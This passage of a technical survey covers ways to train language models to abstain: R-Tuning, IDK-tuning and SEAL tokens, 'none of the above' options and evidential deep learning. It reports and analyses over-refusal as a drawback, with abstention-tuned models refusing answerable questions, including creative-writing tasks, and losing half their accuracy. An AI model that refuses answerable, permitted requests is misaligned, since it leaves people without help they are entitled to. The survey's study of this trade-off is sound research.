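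A control experiment compared three copies of Qwen3 4B trained on the same prompts. Each copy's training data had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and only the factual claims in the answers differed. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the copy trained on known claims refused 214 times, the copy trained on an equal mix of known and unknown claims refused 13 times, and the copy trained on unknown claims refused 4 times. The 302 refusals therefore had almost no effect on biographies when the other examples taught the model to state things it could not recall.

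In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) instead kept the correct answer even for questions a model got wrong. They asked the model every question in its training data, then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The fine-tuned model produces an answer and then a statement of confidence.

They measured average precision, which is high when a model's correct answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. On short factual questions about subjects not used in training, LLaMA 13B scored 77.3%, compared with 64.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. But LLaMA 7B scored 74.6%, below the 78.1% from ordinary fine-tuning. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones did not transfer to new subjects in every model.

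Zhang and colleagues also tested refusals on questions with false premises, questions about invented concepts and questions that nobody can answer. LLaMA 13B refused 96% to 98% of them after R-Tuning and 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these three tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Training on unanswerable questions

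Questions that have no answer are unknown to every model, so training on them does not require testing what each model knows. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used such questions to repair a side effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This training ordinarily rewards a refusal no more than a wrong answer, and after it the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

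The researchers had another model, o3-mini, make problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and rewarded "I don't know" as the correct response. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as "where are all aliens located?"

| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With 10% unanswerable problems |
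|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems refused | 1% | 81% |
| SelfAware questions refused | 1% | 94% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) solved | 90% | 88% |
| Competition problems (AMC 2023) solved | 55% | 47% |

The jump on SelfAware suggests that refusals learned from mathematics transferred to factual questions. But all the answerable tests were mathematical, so the results do not show how often the model refused factual questions it could have answered. When 1% of the training problems were unanswerable, they had little effect. At 50%, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

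Invented names are another source of unknowns. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 plausible names for things that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They recombined parts of real names and discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Across 64 combinations of model, name type and question type, the abstention rate on invented names correlated with the rate on rare real names at 0.777, but with the rate on common ones at only 0.306. Invented names therefore look like reasonable substitutes for obscure real ones, although Jung and Gonen used them for testing, not training.

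Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain in 6% of cases when asked whether an invented term exists, but in 42% when asked what the term means. A training set with only questions about whether things exist could therefore miss the situation in which models make most of these errors.

### Do the refusals generalise?

Refusals can depend on the wording of the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and half of which did not. The model's accuracy on unanswerable questions still fell to zero when the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts. Every problem in Shi and colleagues' training data included such an instruction, so the refusals they measured may also depend on it.

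Abstention also transfers unreliably between subjects. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), models learned to abstain on questions about when things happened. Supervised fine-tuning on these questions somewhat improved results on other kinds of question, but reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. Later fine-tuning can also erode learned abstention, according to earlier work reviewed in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

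More varied training examples help, as they do with images. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal vectors to decide when to abstain. When its training data came from one source, the classifier abstained on 26.9% of the answerable questions in HellaSwag, a test it had not trained on. When the same number of examples came from two sources, it abstained on 9.9%.

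### Refusing questions the model could answer

The main drawback of this kind of training is over-refusal, in which a model refuses questions it could have answered. Becker and colleagues tested their method on sets with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the table's refusal rates for answerable questions can be calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Question set | Unanswerable refused, ordinary training | Unanswerable refused, rewritten data | Answerable refused, ordinary training | Answerable refused, rewritten data |
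|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with invented nouns substituted | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The rewritten data increased correct refusals on all three sets but roughly doubled refusals of answerable questions. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly creative-writing tasks that hardly depend on facts.

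*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a larger loss in two Trust-Align models, which their developers had fine-tuned to abstain. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger. The larger model abstained on 401 answerable questions, and its original model had answered 52.4% of these correctly, not far below its overall accuracy. The fine-tuned model was therefore only slightly more likely to abstain on questions its original had answered incorrectly.

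Some over-refusal comes from the labels, because a model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning and "I don't know" may be the wrong target for a question by the time training ends. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reduced over-refusal by choosing examples based on how certain the model was and how its knowledge changed, as well as whether its original answers were correct.

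Better labels cannot help much when wrong answers look like right ones inside the model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided factual errors into two types. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", an error that has little to do with the name. A model may also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the training text often mentions the two together. To classify each error, the researchers blocked information from passing from the person's name to the answer. They called the error "associated" if this changed the output more than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

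They then trained LLaMA 3 8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors while keeping its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of questions it had previously answered correctly.

Associated errors are the closest counterpart to the letters used to train the digit network to reject photographs, but training on them did not have the same effect. Cheang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to refuse questions with associated errors, and it refused only 33% of new questions of that type and 23.5% of those with unassociated errors. A network can learn to tell letters from digits because their shapes differ. But the internal vectors for "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace largely overlap with those for correct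 answers, because the model recalls both in nearly the same way.

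## Adding an "I don't know" output to the vocabulary

Training a language model to write "I don't know" leaves its vocabulary unchanged. Researchers have also tried adding a separate output for "unknown", similar to the background class in an image classifier.

### A constant in the denominator

Matan and colleagues created the simplest unknown class by adding a constant, exp(α), to the softmax denominator. It works like an extra class whose logit is always α, which gives the other logits a reference point. When α is 3, the probability of "none of the above" is 0.64 for logits of 2, 1 and 0 but below 0.0001 for logits of 12, 11 and 10.

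Dhamija and colleagues point out that the constant also changes training, because the loss is now higher when the logits are smaller than α. For a picture of a cat, the loss is 1.440 when the logits are 2, 1 and 0, but 0.408 when they are 12, 11 and 10. Training therefore raises the logits of familiar pictures. The logits of unfamiliar pictures are meant to stay lower, but training does nothing to keep them low unless it includes examples of such pictures.

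Some language models already contain such a constant in their attention layers. An attention head collects information from earlier tokens, using softmax to weight each one. The weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) reports that models tend to put the excess weight on the first tokens of the text. The paper also describes Miller's 2023 remedy of adding a constant to the softmax denominator.

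OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that each attention head in these two open models has a learned constant of this kind, which lets the head attend to no tokens. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash has one too. The constant means "attend to nothing", not "I don't know". For example, a head that matches brackets has nothing to attend to in a sentence without brackets, even if the model has learned the facts in that sentence well. The next-token distribution of the gpt-oss models still adds up to one over their vocabulary of about 201,000 tokens.

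### Why a new token gets no probability

Adding an [IDK] token to a vocabulary takes little work, since the final matrix needs only one more row to compute its logit. But ordinary training would never teach the model to use it. The token never occurs in the text, so its target is zero at every position. Training therefore only lowers its logit, and its probability approaches zero.

The old unk symbol did not have this problem because researchers replaced rare words in the training text with it. To make [IDK] useful, someone similarly has to decide where it should be the target.

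### IDK-tuning

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, let the model's own mistakes decide. Their method, IDK-tuning, continues a model's training on ordinary text and needs no labelled questions. At each position, it compares the probability of the token that actually comes next, called the gold token, with the highest probability the model gave to any token. It then moves a share λ of the target from the gold token to [IDK]:

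λ = Π × (1 − p_gold / p_top)

If the gold token is the model's top choice, λ is zero and the target stays the same. Cohen and colleagues set Π, the cap on the share, to one half.

Suppose the model gives the gold token a probability of 0.1 and its top choice, a different token, 0.5. The ratio is 0.2, so λ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The target becomes 0.6 for the gold token and 0.4 for [IDK], and the loss is

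−0.6 × log p_gold − 0.4 × log p_IDK

In ordinary training, the upward push on the gold token's logit would be 0.9. Here it is 0.5, and the [IDK] logit gets an upward push of nearly 0.4. The model still learns the fact from the text, but more weakly, and it also learns that its prediction failed here.

The cap prevents [IDK] from having a larger share of the target than the gold token. [IDK] can still become the model's top prediction because similar contexts have different gold tokens. For example, across many sentences about birthdays that the model hasn't learned, each month is the gold token only some of the time, but [IDK] receives part of the target whenever the model's top choice is wrong.

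To discourage false alarms, the method also adds a penalty of −log(1 − p_IDK) to the loss whenever the gold token is the model's top choice. The penalty is 0.01 if [IDK] has a probability of 0.01, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.9.

Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere. One likely reason is that p_top can be the probability of [IDK]. Once [IDK] is the top choice, the ratio of the gold token's probability to p_top falls, which moves more of the target to [IDK].

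### Results on factual questions

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using about a billion tokens of text. They then tested the trained model on incomplete factual sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". Precision is the share of correct answers among the sentences where the model did not produce [IDK]. Recall is the share of all sentences that it completed correctly, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The original model never abstains, so its precision, recall and F1 are equal.

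Three other ways to abstain served as baselines for IDK-tuning. The first rejects answers whose first token falls below a probability threshold. The second, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and abstains unless one group contains more than half of them.

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA F1 | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | PopQA F1 |
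|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Probability threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| P(True) | 58.8 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 40.3 | 29.0 | 33.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| IDK-tuning | 72.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 32.5 |

On TriviaQA, precision rose by 20.5 points with no loss of recall. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the tuned model answered only about 26% of the sentences. Wrong answers fell from 64.5% of all sentences to about 6%, but correct answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%, and the tuned model's F1 was lower than the original model's.

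IDK-tuning had a higher F1 than semantic entropy on all five factual test sets, but only by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Its practical advantage is that it needs one answer per question instead of several. A copy of the model trained on the same text with ordinary cross-entropy performed about the same as the original, so the improvement did not come from the additional training text.

The method failed on the two smallest models tested, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. Their initial probability for [IDK] was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The loss contains the logarithm of this probability, so the loss became very large and destabilised training. The models' predictions moved towards a uniform distribution, and at the worst point none of Pythia-160m's predictions were correct. Both models partly recovered but remained worse than before. The next size up, Pythia-410m, also started with a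 probability below five in a billion, but that was large enough to avoid the collapse. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better starting value for the token might prevent the collapse in small models.

To see what errors remained, they examined 200 of each tuned model's answers that did not contain the correct one.

| Type of error | Mistral-7B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as the original model | 68.5% | 59.5% | 52% |
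| Wrong where the original was right | 9% | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| A different wrong answer | 6.5% | 12.5% | 22% |
| Abstained in words such as "unknown" | 16% | 14.5% | 7.5% |

About a sixth of Mistral's supposed errors were therefore abstentions written with the ordinary vocabulary. Most of the rest were answers that tuning had not changed.

### Ignorance or a hard prediction?

The formula for λ uses only two probabilities, so it cannot distinguish between different reasons the model's top choice was wrong. The table applies the formula to cases of chance and cases of ignorance. The loaded die lands on six half the time and on each of the other faces a tenth of the time, and the model has learned these probabilities exactly.

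| Case | Gold token | Top token | Target moved to [IDK] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unknown birthday, all twelve months equally likely | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Loaded die lands on two | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Unlearned fact, with one wrong answer favoured | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The fair coin correctly produces no [IDK] signal, but complete ignorance about a birthday also produces none if the model spreads its probability evenly. The loaded die and the unlearned fact produce the same signal, although there is nothing more to learn about the die. Averaged over all rolls of the die, 0.2 of the target probability goes to [IDK]. The penalty for false alarms reduces the effect of this target, but if training continued until the probabilities settled, [IDK] would still have a probability of about 0.15, more than twice that of any face except six.

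At most positions in ordinary text, such as after "Vänern is", many continuations are natural and some are much more common than others, so the actual next word is often not the one the model ranks highest. Cohen and colleagues saw behaviour consistent with this when they tested the tuned Mistral on summarising. [IDK] was so likely to appear in longer texts that they told the program to ignore it, and the resulting summaries were only slightly worse than the original model's. They also suggest applying the method only to certain tokens, such as names, because elsewhere the objective may be ill-posed.

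The [IDK] token marks a prediction that is likely to be wrong, whatever the reason. In the factual tests, the reason is usually ignorance, because each sentence has only one or a few correct completions. Cohen and colleagues did not test prompts about chance events, such as coin flips or dice rolls, where a token for ignorance should not appear.

### Successors to IDK-tuning

Later methods apply the token to questions and answers instead of all text, which avoids many of the positions where several continuations are acceptable. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, use the same target formula, cap and type of penalty during fine-tuning, with a token called [REJ]. They aim to keep a model from learning to invent facts when its fine-tuning data contains answers it hasn't already learned.

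Their method, SEAL, normally never outputs the token. It uses [REJ] to choose between possible answers, by subtracting a penalty from the log-probability of each one:

penalty = average over tokens of log(1 / (1 − p_REJ))

A token where [REJ] has a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to this average, and a token where its probability is 0.1 contributes 0.11. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The biography score is the percentage of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports.

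| Version | TriviaQA | PopQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.0 | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 32.3 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning with [REJ] | 65.6 | 36.3 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuning with [REJ], plus the penalty when choosing answers | 66.5 | 39.0 | 29.8 |

Fine-tuning with [REJ] recovered part of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning lost, and on PopQA it did better than the base model. Some of the further gain in the last row may come from the search itself, because that version compared eight candidates at each step, while the others took the most probable token.

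Huang and colleagues also measured the probability of [REJ] on 500 PopQA questions rewritten as incomplete sentences, such as "George Rankin is a". [REJ] had a probability below 0.1 for 75.2% of the questions the model could answer, and was among the top three predictions for 77.8% of those it couldn't. This is better evidence that the token's probability depends on what the model knows, because both groups contain the same kind of short factual sentence. The test doesn't show how probable the token would be when an outcome depends on chance.

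In another version, the model can output [REJ]. When it does, the program discards the unfinished answer and has the model write a refusal. Raising the cap made the model reject more of the questions it couldn't answer, but somewhat lowered its accuracy on those it could.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) criticises such methods for making the decision at each token, and instead bases it on the whole question. The researchers sampled five answers to every training question from the base model. If all five were wrong, they added an "I don't know" token after the correct answer. They also gave more weight in training to questions the model usually answered correctly, so a question with five correct answers counted six times as much as one with none.

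The token comes last so that the model generates the answer before flagging it or leaving it unflagged. This worked better than putting the token first or replacing the answer with it. The user can also block the token and get an ordinary answer.

The researchers compared their method with a version of R-Tuning that used the same token, using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters for both. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, R-Tuning flagged 50.2% of correct answers as unknown, while the new method flagged 11.4%. On medical questions, the rates were 75.3% and 21.6%. Of the medical answers that the new method flagged, 91.2% were wrong, only about 10 percentage points more than the error rate for all its medical answers, which was about 81%.

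Adding the token also lowered accuracy. Averaged over three question sets, the model's accuracy was 38.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.2% with the new weighting alone and 37.0% with both the weighting and the token. SEAL's accuracy was 4 points lower than the new method's on two sets of questions from outside the training data, but this comparison counted every SEAL response containing the token as wrong, even if the answer in it was right.

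Sampling five answers partly addresses the problem with chance, because the training questions have correct answers and the token depends on whether the model can produce them. But it requires labelled questions, which IDK-tuning had avoided.

### "None of the above" as an option

In multiple-choice tests, an "unknown" output can be one of the options. "None of the above" consists of ordinary words that occur in training text, so its probability need not fall to zero. It has a different meaning from [IDK], though, because a model should choose it when it has worked out the answer to a sum and that answer isn't listed.

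Models choose "none of the above" too rarely when it is right. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on the MMLU exam questions. When they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", scores typically fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores hardly changed when the phrase replaced a wrong option. The drop was much smaller in college mathematics (18%) than in business ethics (66%), probably because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem before comparing the options.

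Models that reason step by step before answering seem to lose less accuracy. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same change to 68 medical questions, and a clinician checked each one. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, while that of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Newer models still make this mistake, even when they are explicitly allowed to abstain. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and told models to answer "abstain" if no option was valid. They also told the models that a correct answer earned 4 points, abstaining 0 and a wrong choice −1. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three runs before the correct option was removed.

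| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Chose a wrong option on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

These errors are hard to explain as missing knowledge. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 barely changed the error rates, even though guessing is worthwhile above an 11% chance of being right with the smaller penalty and only above 33% with the larger one. The wording of the instructions mattered more. When they mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate was 31.2% instead of 9.1%.

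How often a model chooses "none of the above" also depends on the other options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that models chose it in 93% to 100% of cases when the wrong options were picked at random from elsewhere in the dataset. They chose it in only 7% to 37% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights when the options were the original wrong choices. OpenMax has a similar weakness with unknown classes that resemble known ones.

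Some models also choose "none of the above" for poor reasons. In *RealFin* (2026), a test with financial questions, several models correctly chose it more than 85% of the time, but their explanations identified the problem in only 8% to 30% of cases. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found that the two models that chose "none of the above" most often also chose it readily when the correct answer was listed. Models in that study almost never chose "I don't know", although it was available.

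A model can give an "I don't know" option low probability even when no other option fits. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos and found that they usually gave "none of the above" a probability near zero. Removing the correct answer barely lowered the models' confidence in the answer they chose.

### Making "unknown" sometimes correct

One possible reason for these results is that "none of the above" is rarely an option. Tam and colleagues found it in only 352 of the 14,042 MMLU questions, or 2.5%. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with pairs of right and wrong responses to questions where "none of the above" was sometimes the correct answer and sometimes a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The model therefore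 became more likely to choose the option, but only partly better at identifying when it was correct.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Known*, use a similar idea for sorting texts into categories. Their method, UnLLM, gives a language model a text and a random subset of the known labels. The model should output the right label if the subset contains it, and "unknown" otherwise. For instance, a message about a lost bank card should be labeled "lost card" when that label is offered, and "unknown" when the only choices are "exchange rate" and "change PIN".

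This gives the model examples of "unknown" without anyone having to collect texts from outside the known categories. It also teaches the model that the right output depends on the labels offered, which the review classifier had not learned when it received a train timetable. Chen and colleagues report that UnLLM beat the best earlier methods on six benchmarks.

UnLLM's training examples of "unknown" come from known categories, so they may not resemble the new topics the model will later have to reject. A developer would normally list every known label in the prompt, but with that full list, none of the training texts is an example of "unknown". UnLLM therefore depends on the model applying what it learned from shorter lists to the full one.

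## Counting evidence for each class

An [IDK] token or a "none of the above" option adds a separate output for "unknown". Evidential deep learning instead keeps the list of classes and treats each output as an amount of evidence, like a count of observations. A small total means the model has little evidence for any class, information that softmax discards when it normalizes the outputs to sum to one. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) developed the method for image classifiers in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*.

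### Belief, evidence and vacuity

Sensoy and colleagues use a simplified form of evidence theory. Each of the K classes has a belief mass b, and one further mass, u, goes to the set of all K classes together. This last mass is the vacuity, the share of belief that the network leaves unassigned. The masses add up to one:

u + b₁ + … + b_K = 1

The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, e₁ to e_K, none of which can be negative. The masses follow from these amounts:

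- S = (e₁ + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)
- belief in class k: b_k = e_k / S
- vacuity: u = K / S

With no evidence, S equals K, every belief is zero, and the vacuity is 1. Evidence for any class raises S and lowers the vacuity.

The same numbers define a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter per class, α_k = e_k + 1. If there is no evidence, every parameter is 1, and the Dirichlet treats every possible set of class probabilities as equally plausible, as Beta(1,1) does for a coin. Each unit of evidence then counts as one observation of that class. The predicted probability of class k is α_k / S.

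In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a network assigns a belief of 0.8 to one of ten classes and zero to the other nine. The vacuity is 0.2, so S is 10 / 0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the favoured class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The Dirichlet parameter is 41 for that class and 1 for each of the others. The predicted probabilities are therefore 0.82 and 0.02, which amounts to dividing the vacuity equally among all ten classes.

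With two classes, the Dirichlet is a Beta distribution, so the two coins compared earlier fit directly into this scheme.

| | Coin known to be fair | Coin about which nothing is known |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for heads and for tails | 999 each | 0 each |
| Second-order distribution | Beta(1000,1000) | Beta(1,1) |
| Belief in heads and in tails | 0.4995 each | 0 each |
| Vacuity | 0.001 | 1 |
| Predicted probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

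Softmax would report only the last row. The vacuity supplies the missing second number, provided that the network learns to output it correctly.

Some versions of the method calculate the evidence for a class as the exponential of its logit. The vacuity is then K / (K + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), which equals the probability of "none of the above" in a softmax with a constant of K added to the denominator. For three animals, the vacuity is 0.213 when the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and about 0.00001 when they are 12, 11 and 10. Evidential deep learning differs from the older softmax method in how it trains the network.

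### The squared-error loss and its penalty

Sensoy and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They tried three losses and chose squared error because the other two produced excessive beliefs and less stable results. Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let p_k be the predicted probability α_k / S. The loss for one picture is the sum over all classes of

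(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

The first term measures the error in the prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as the total evidence grows.

This loss can leave a network with evidence for wrong classes. For instance, a network may learn to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for the digit zero, although a few sixes have the same stroke. Reducing the evidence for zero would help with those sixes but might raise the loss over all the pictures. Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty. It removes the evidence for the correct class, then measures how far the remaining Dirichlet is from one with no evidence. The distance used is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The penalty's weight rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

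The table shows the loss for three possible outputs in the ten-class example, with the penalty at full weight.

| Output | Squared-error loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units of evidence for the correct class | 0.04 | 0 |
| No evidence | 0.98 | 0 |
| 40 units of evidence for a wrong class | 1.64 | 13.4 |

If a network had to assign either 40 units of evidence to one class or no evidence at all, the 40 units would give a lower expected loss only when that class was correct more than 94% of the time. The loss therefore rewards withholding evidence.

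### The first results

Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit one and gave it to a softmax network and an evidential network. The softmax network assigned high probability to "2" between 60 and 100 degrees and to "5" between 110 and 130 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, then trained on five of the CIFAR-10 categories and tested on the other five. In both tests, the evidential network was more uncertain about the unfamiliar pictures than the alternatives were, which included ensembles and Bayesian networks. It correctly classified 99.3% of familiar digits and 83% of familiar CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 99.4% and 76% for softmax. It was also more uncertain about its errors on adversarial images.

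In these comparisons, the researchers measured the entropy of every method's predicted probabilities, because the other methods had no vacuity to compare. The results show that evidential training flattens predictions for unfamiliar pictures, as the Entropic Open-Set loss does, but not that vacuity can tell ignorance from chance.

### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales proposed a similar method, Prior Networks, in 2018. A Prior Network also outputs a Dirichlet, but its training includes examples of unfamiliar inputs, so it belongs with the methods that learn from known unknowns. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, describe its two training targets:

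- For a familiar picture, the correct class has a parameter of 1 + ν and every other class has 1, where the developer sets ν to a large number such as 100.
- For an unfamiliar picture, every class has a parameter of 1.

With ten classes and ν at 100, the target vacuity is 10/110 = 0.091 for familiar pictures and 1 for unfamiliar ones.

The 2018 loss handled inputs with varying labels poorly. For a fair coin, half of the targets put nearly all the probability on heads and half put it on tails. The loss made the network spread one Dirichlet widely enough to cover both extremes, so a coin known to be fair looked like one whose bias was unknown. Malinin and Gales reversed the KL divergence in 2019, which made the best output a compromise between the targets, a Dirichlet with parameters of 51 and 51.

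### Labels do not reveal the total

A training image has a label, but no record of how much total evidence the network should output for it. A network can learn the proportions between the Dirichlet parameters from labels, but something else has to determine their total.

Jürgens and colleagues analyse two ways of scoring a Dirichlet against labels. The first computes the predicted probabilities α_k / S, where S is the sum of the parameters, and applies an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy to them. Parameters of (6, 3, 1) and (600, 300, 100) have the same loss, because both predict 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss therefore doesn't determine S, and repeated training runs on the same data can end with very different values of it.

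The other way, used by Sensoy and colleagues, averages the loss over all possible class probabilities, weighted by the Dirichlet. This favours the largest possible total. For a fair coin with equal evidence on both sides, the squared-error loss without its penalty is 0.5 + 0.5/(S + 1), which is 0.667 with no evidence and 0.50025 when S is 2,000. The loss keeps falling as evidence is added, even if the network was trained on only a few tosses.

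The penalty prevents this runaway growth, but its strength determines how much uncertainty the network reports. Jürgens and colleagues describe it as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples as a whole. The network can divide this budget among its inputs, but the developer sets the total by choosing the penalty weight.

To check the results, they defined a reference distribution, which is the spread of predictions you would get for an input by training an ordinary network on each of many fresh training sets of the same size. This spread shows how much the predictions depend on which examples happened to be in the training set. Ideally, an evidential network would output a similar spread after training on just one set.

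They tested this on an artificial problem with one input number, where the true probability of a positive label varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They approximated the reference with 100 training sets. Without a penalty, the evidential network trained on averaged losses showed almost no uncertainty about its probabilities for any input. The penalty widened its uncertainty, but the result still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Varying the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.5 did not noticeably improve the match.

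The reference distribution is a limited standard because it depends on the network's design. If all 100 networks made the same mistake about an unfamiliar input, the reference would show little uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as a measure of the true amount of ignorance.

Shen and colleagues review related objections that Bengs and colleagues raised in 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a measure of ignorance: it should fall as the training set grows, and with unlimited data the second-order distribution should shrink to a single point. They argued that a common evidential loss fails these requirements for various penalty weights. Shen and colleagues found an error in two of the three proofs, and one of the theorems does not hold once the error is corrected. They replaced the argument with a more general one that confirms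 the main objection.

In 2023, Bengs and colleagues argued that virtually no proper scoring rules exist for second-order distributions. A proper scoring rule is a loss, such as cross-entropy, that a forecaster minimises by stating their real probabilities. According to Shen and colleagues, this argument applies to losses that score a Dirichlet against labels, so it does not rule out training a network to match a second-order distribution obtained another way.

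### Why more data does not lower the vacuity

The argument of Shen and colleagues is easiest to follow for losses that use the logarithm of a class probability. Let Q be the Dirichlet that the network outputs for an input, and let π₁ to π_K be class probabilities drawn from it. If the label is y, the loss is

average over Q of (−log π_y) + λ × KL(Q ‖ Dir(α₀))

Here Dir(α₀) is the starting distribution, usually with every parameter equal to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Let η_k be the true probability that such an input has label k, and let ν = 1/λ. The best possible output follows in four steps:

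1. Average the loss over the labels. The first term becomes the average over Q of −(η₁ log π₁ + … + η_K log π_K).
2. Multiply the whole loss by ν, which does not change which Q is best. The first term is now the average of −log(π₁^(νη₁) × … × π_K^(νη_K)), and the KL divergence has a weight of 1.
3. Combine the product in step 2 with the density of Dir(α₀), which is proportional to π₁^(α₀−1) × … × π_K^(α₀−1). Adding the exponents gives α₀ + νη_k − 1 for class k, which is the density of another Dirichlet, Dir(α₀ + νη).
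4. The loss is therefore the KL divergence between Q and Dir(α₀ + νη), plus a constant. The divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

The best achievable output is Dir(α₀ + νη), and the number of training examples appears nowhere in it. When α₀ is 1, the parameters add up to K + ν, because the true probabilities add up to one. The vacuity is then

u = K / (K + ν)

With K = 10 classes and ν = 100, the uncertainty K/(K + ν) is 0.091 for every familiar input, however much data the network has seen. Counting n labels for an input would give a total of K + n, so the loss in effect replaces the count n with a constant, ν, that the developer chooses.

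Experimental results matched the theorem. When Shen and colleagues trained several evidential networks on increasing amounts of data, their accuracy on new pictures rose, but their average measured ignorance hardly changed.

The constant ν also distorts the measure of chance, which is the average entropy of the class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, but the best output for it gives 0.84 bits when ν is 2 and 0.99 bits when ν is 100.

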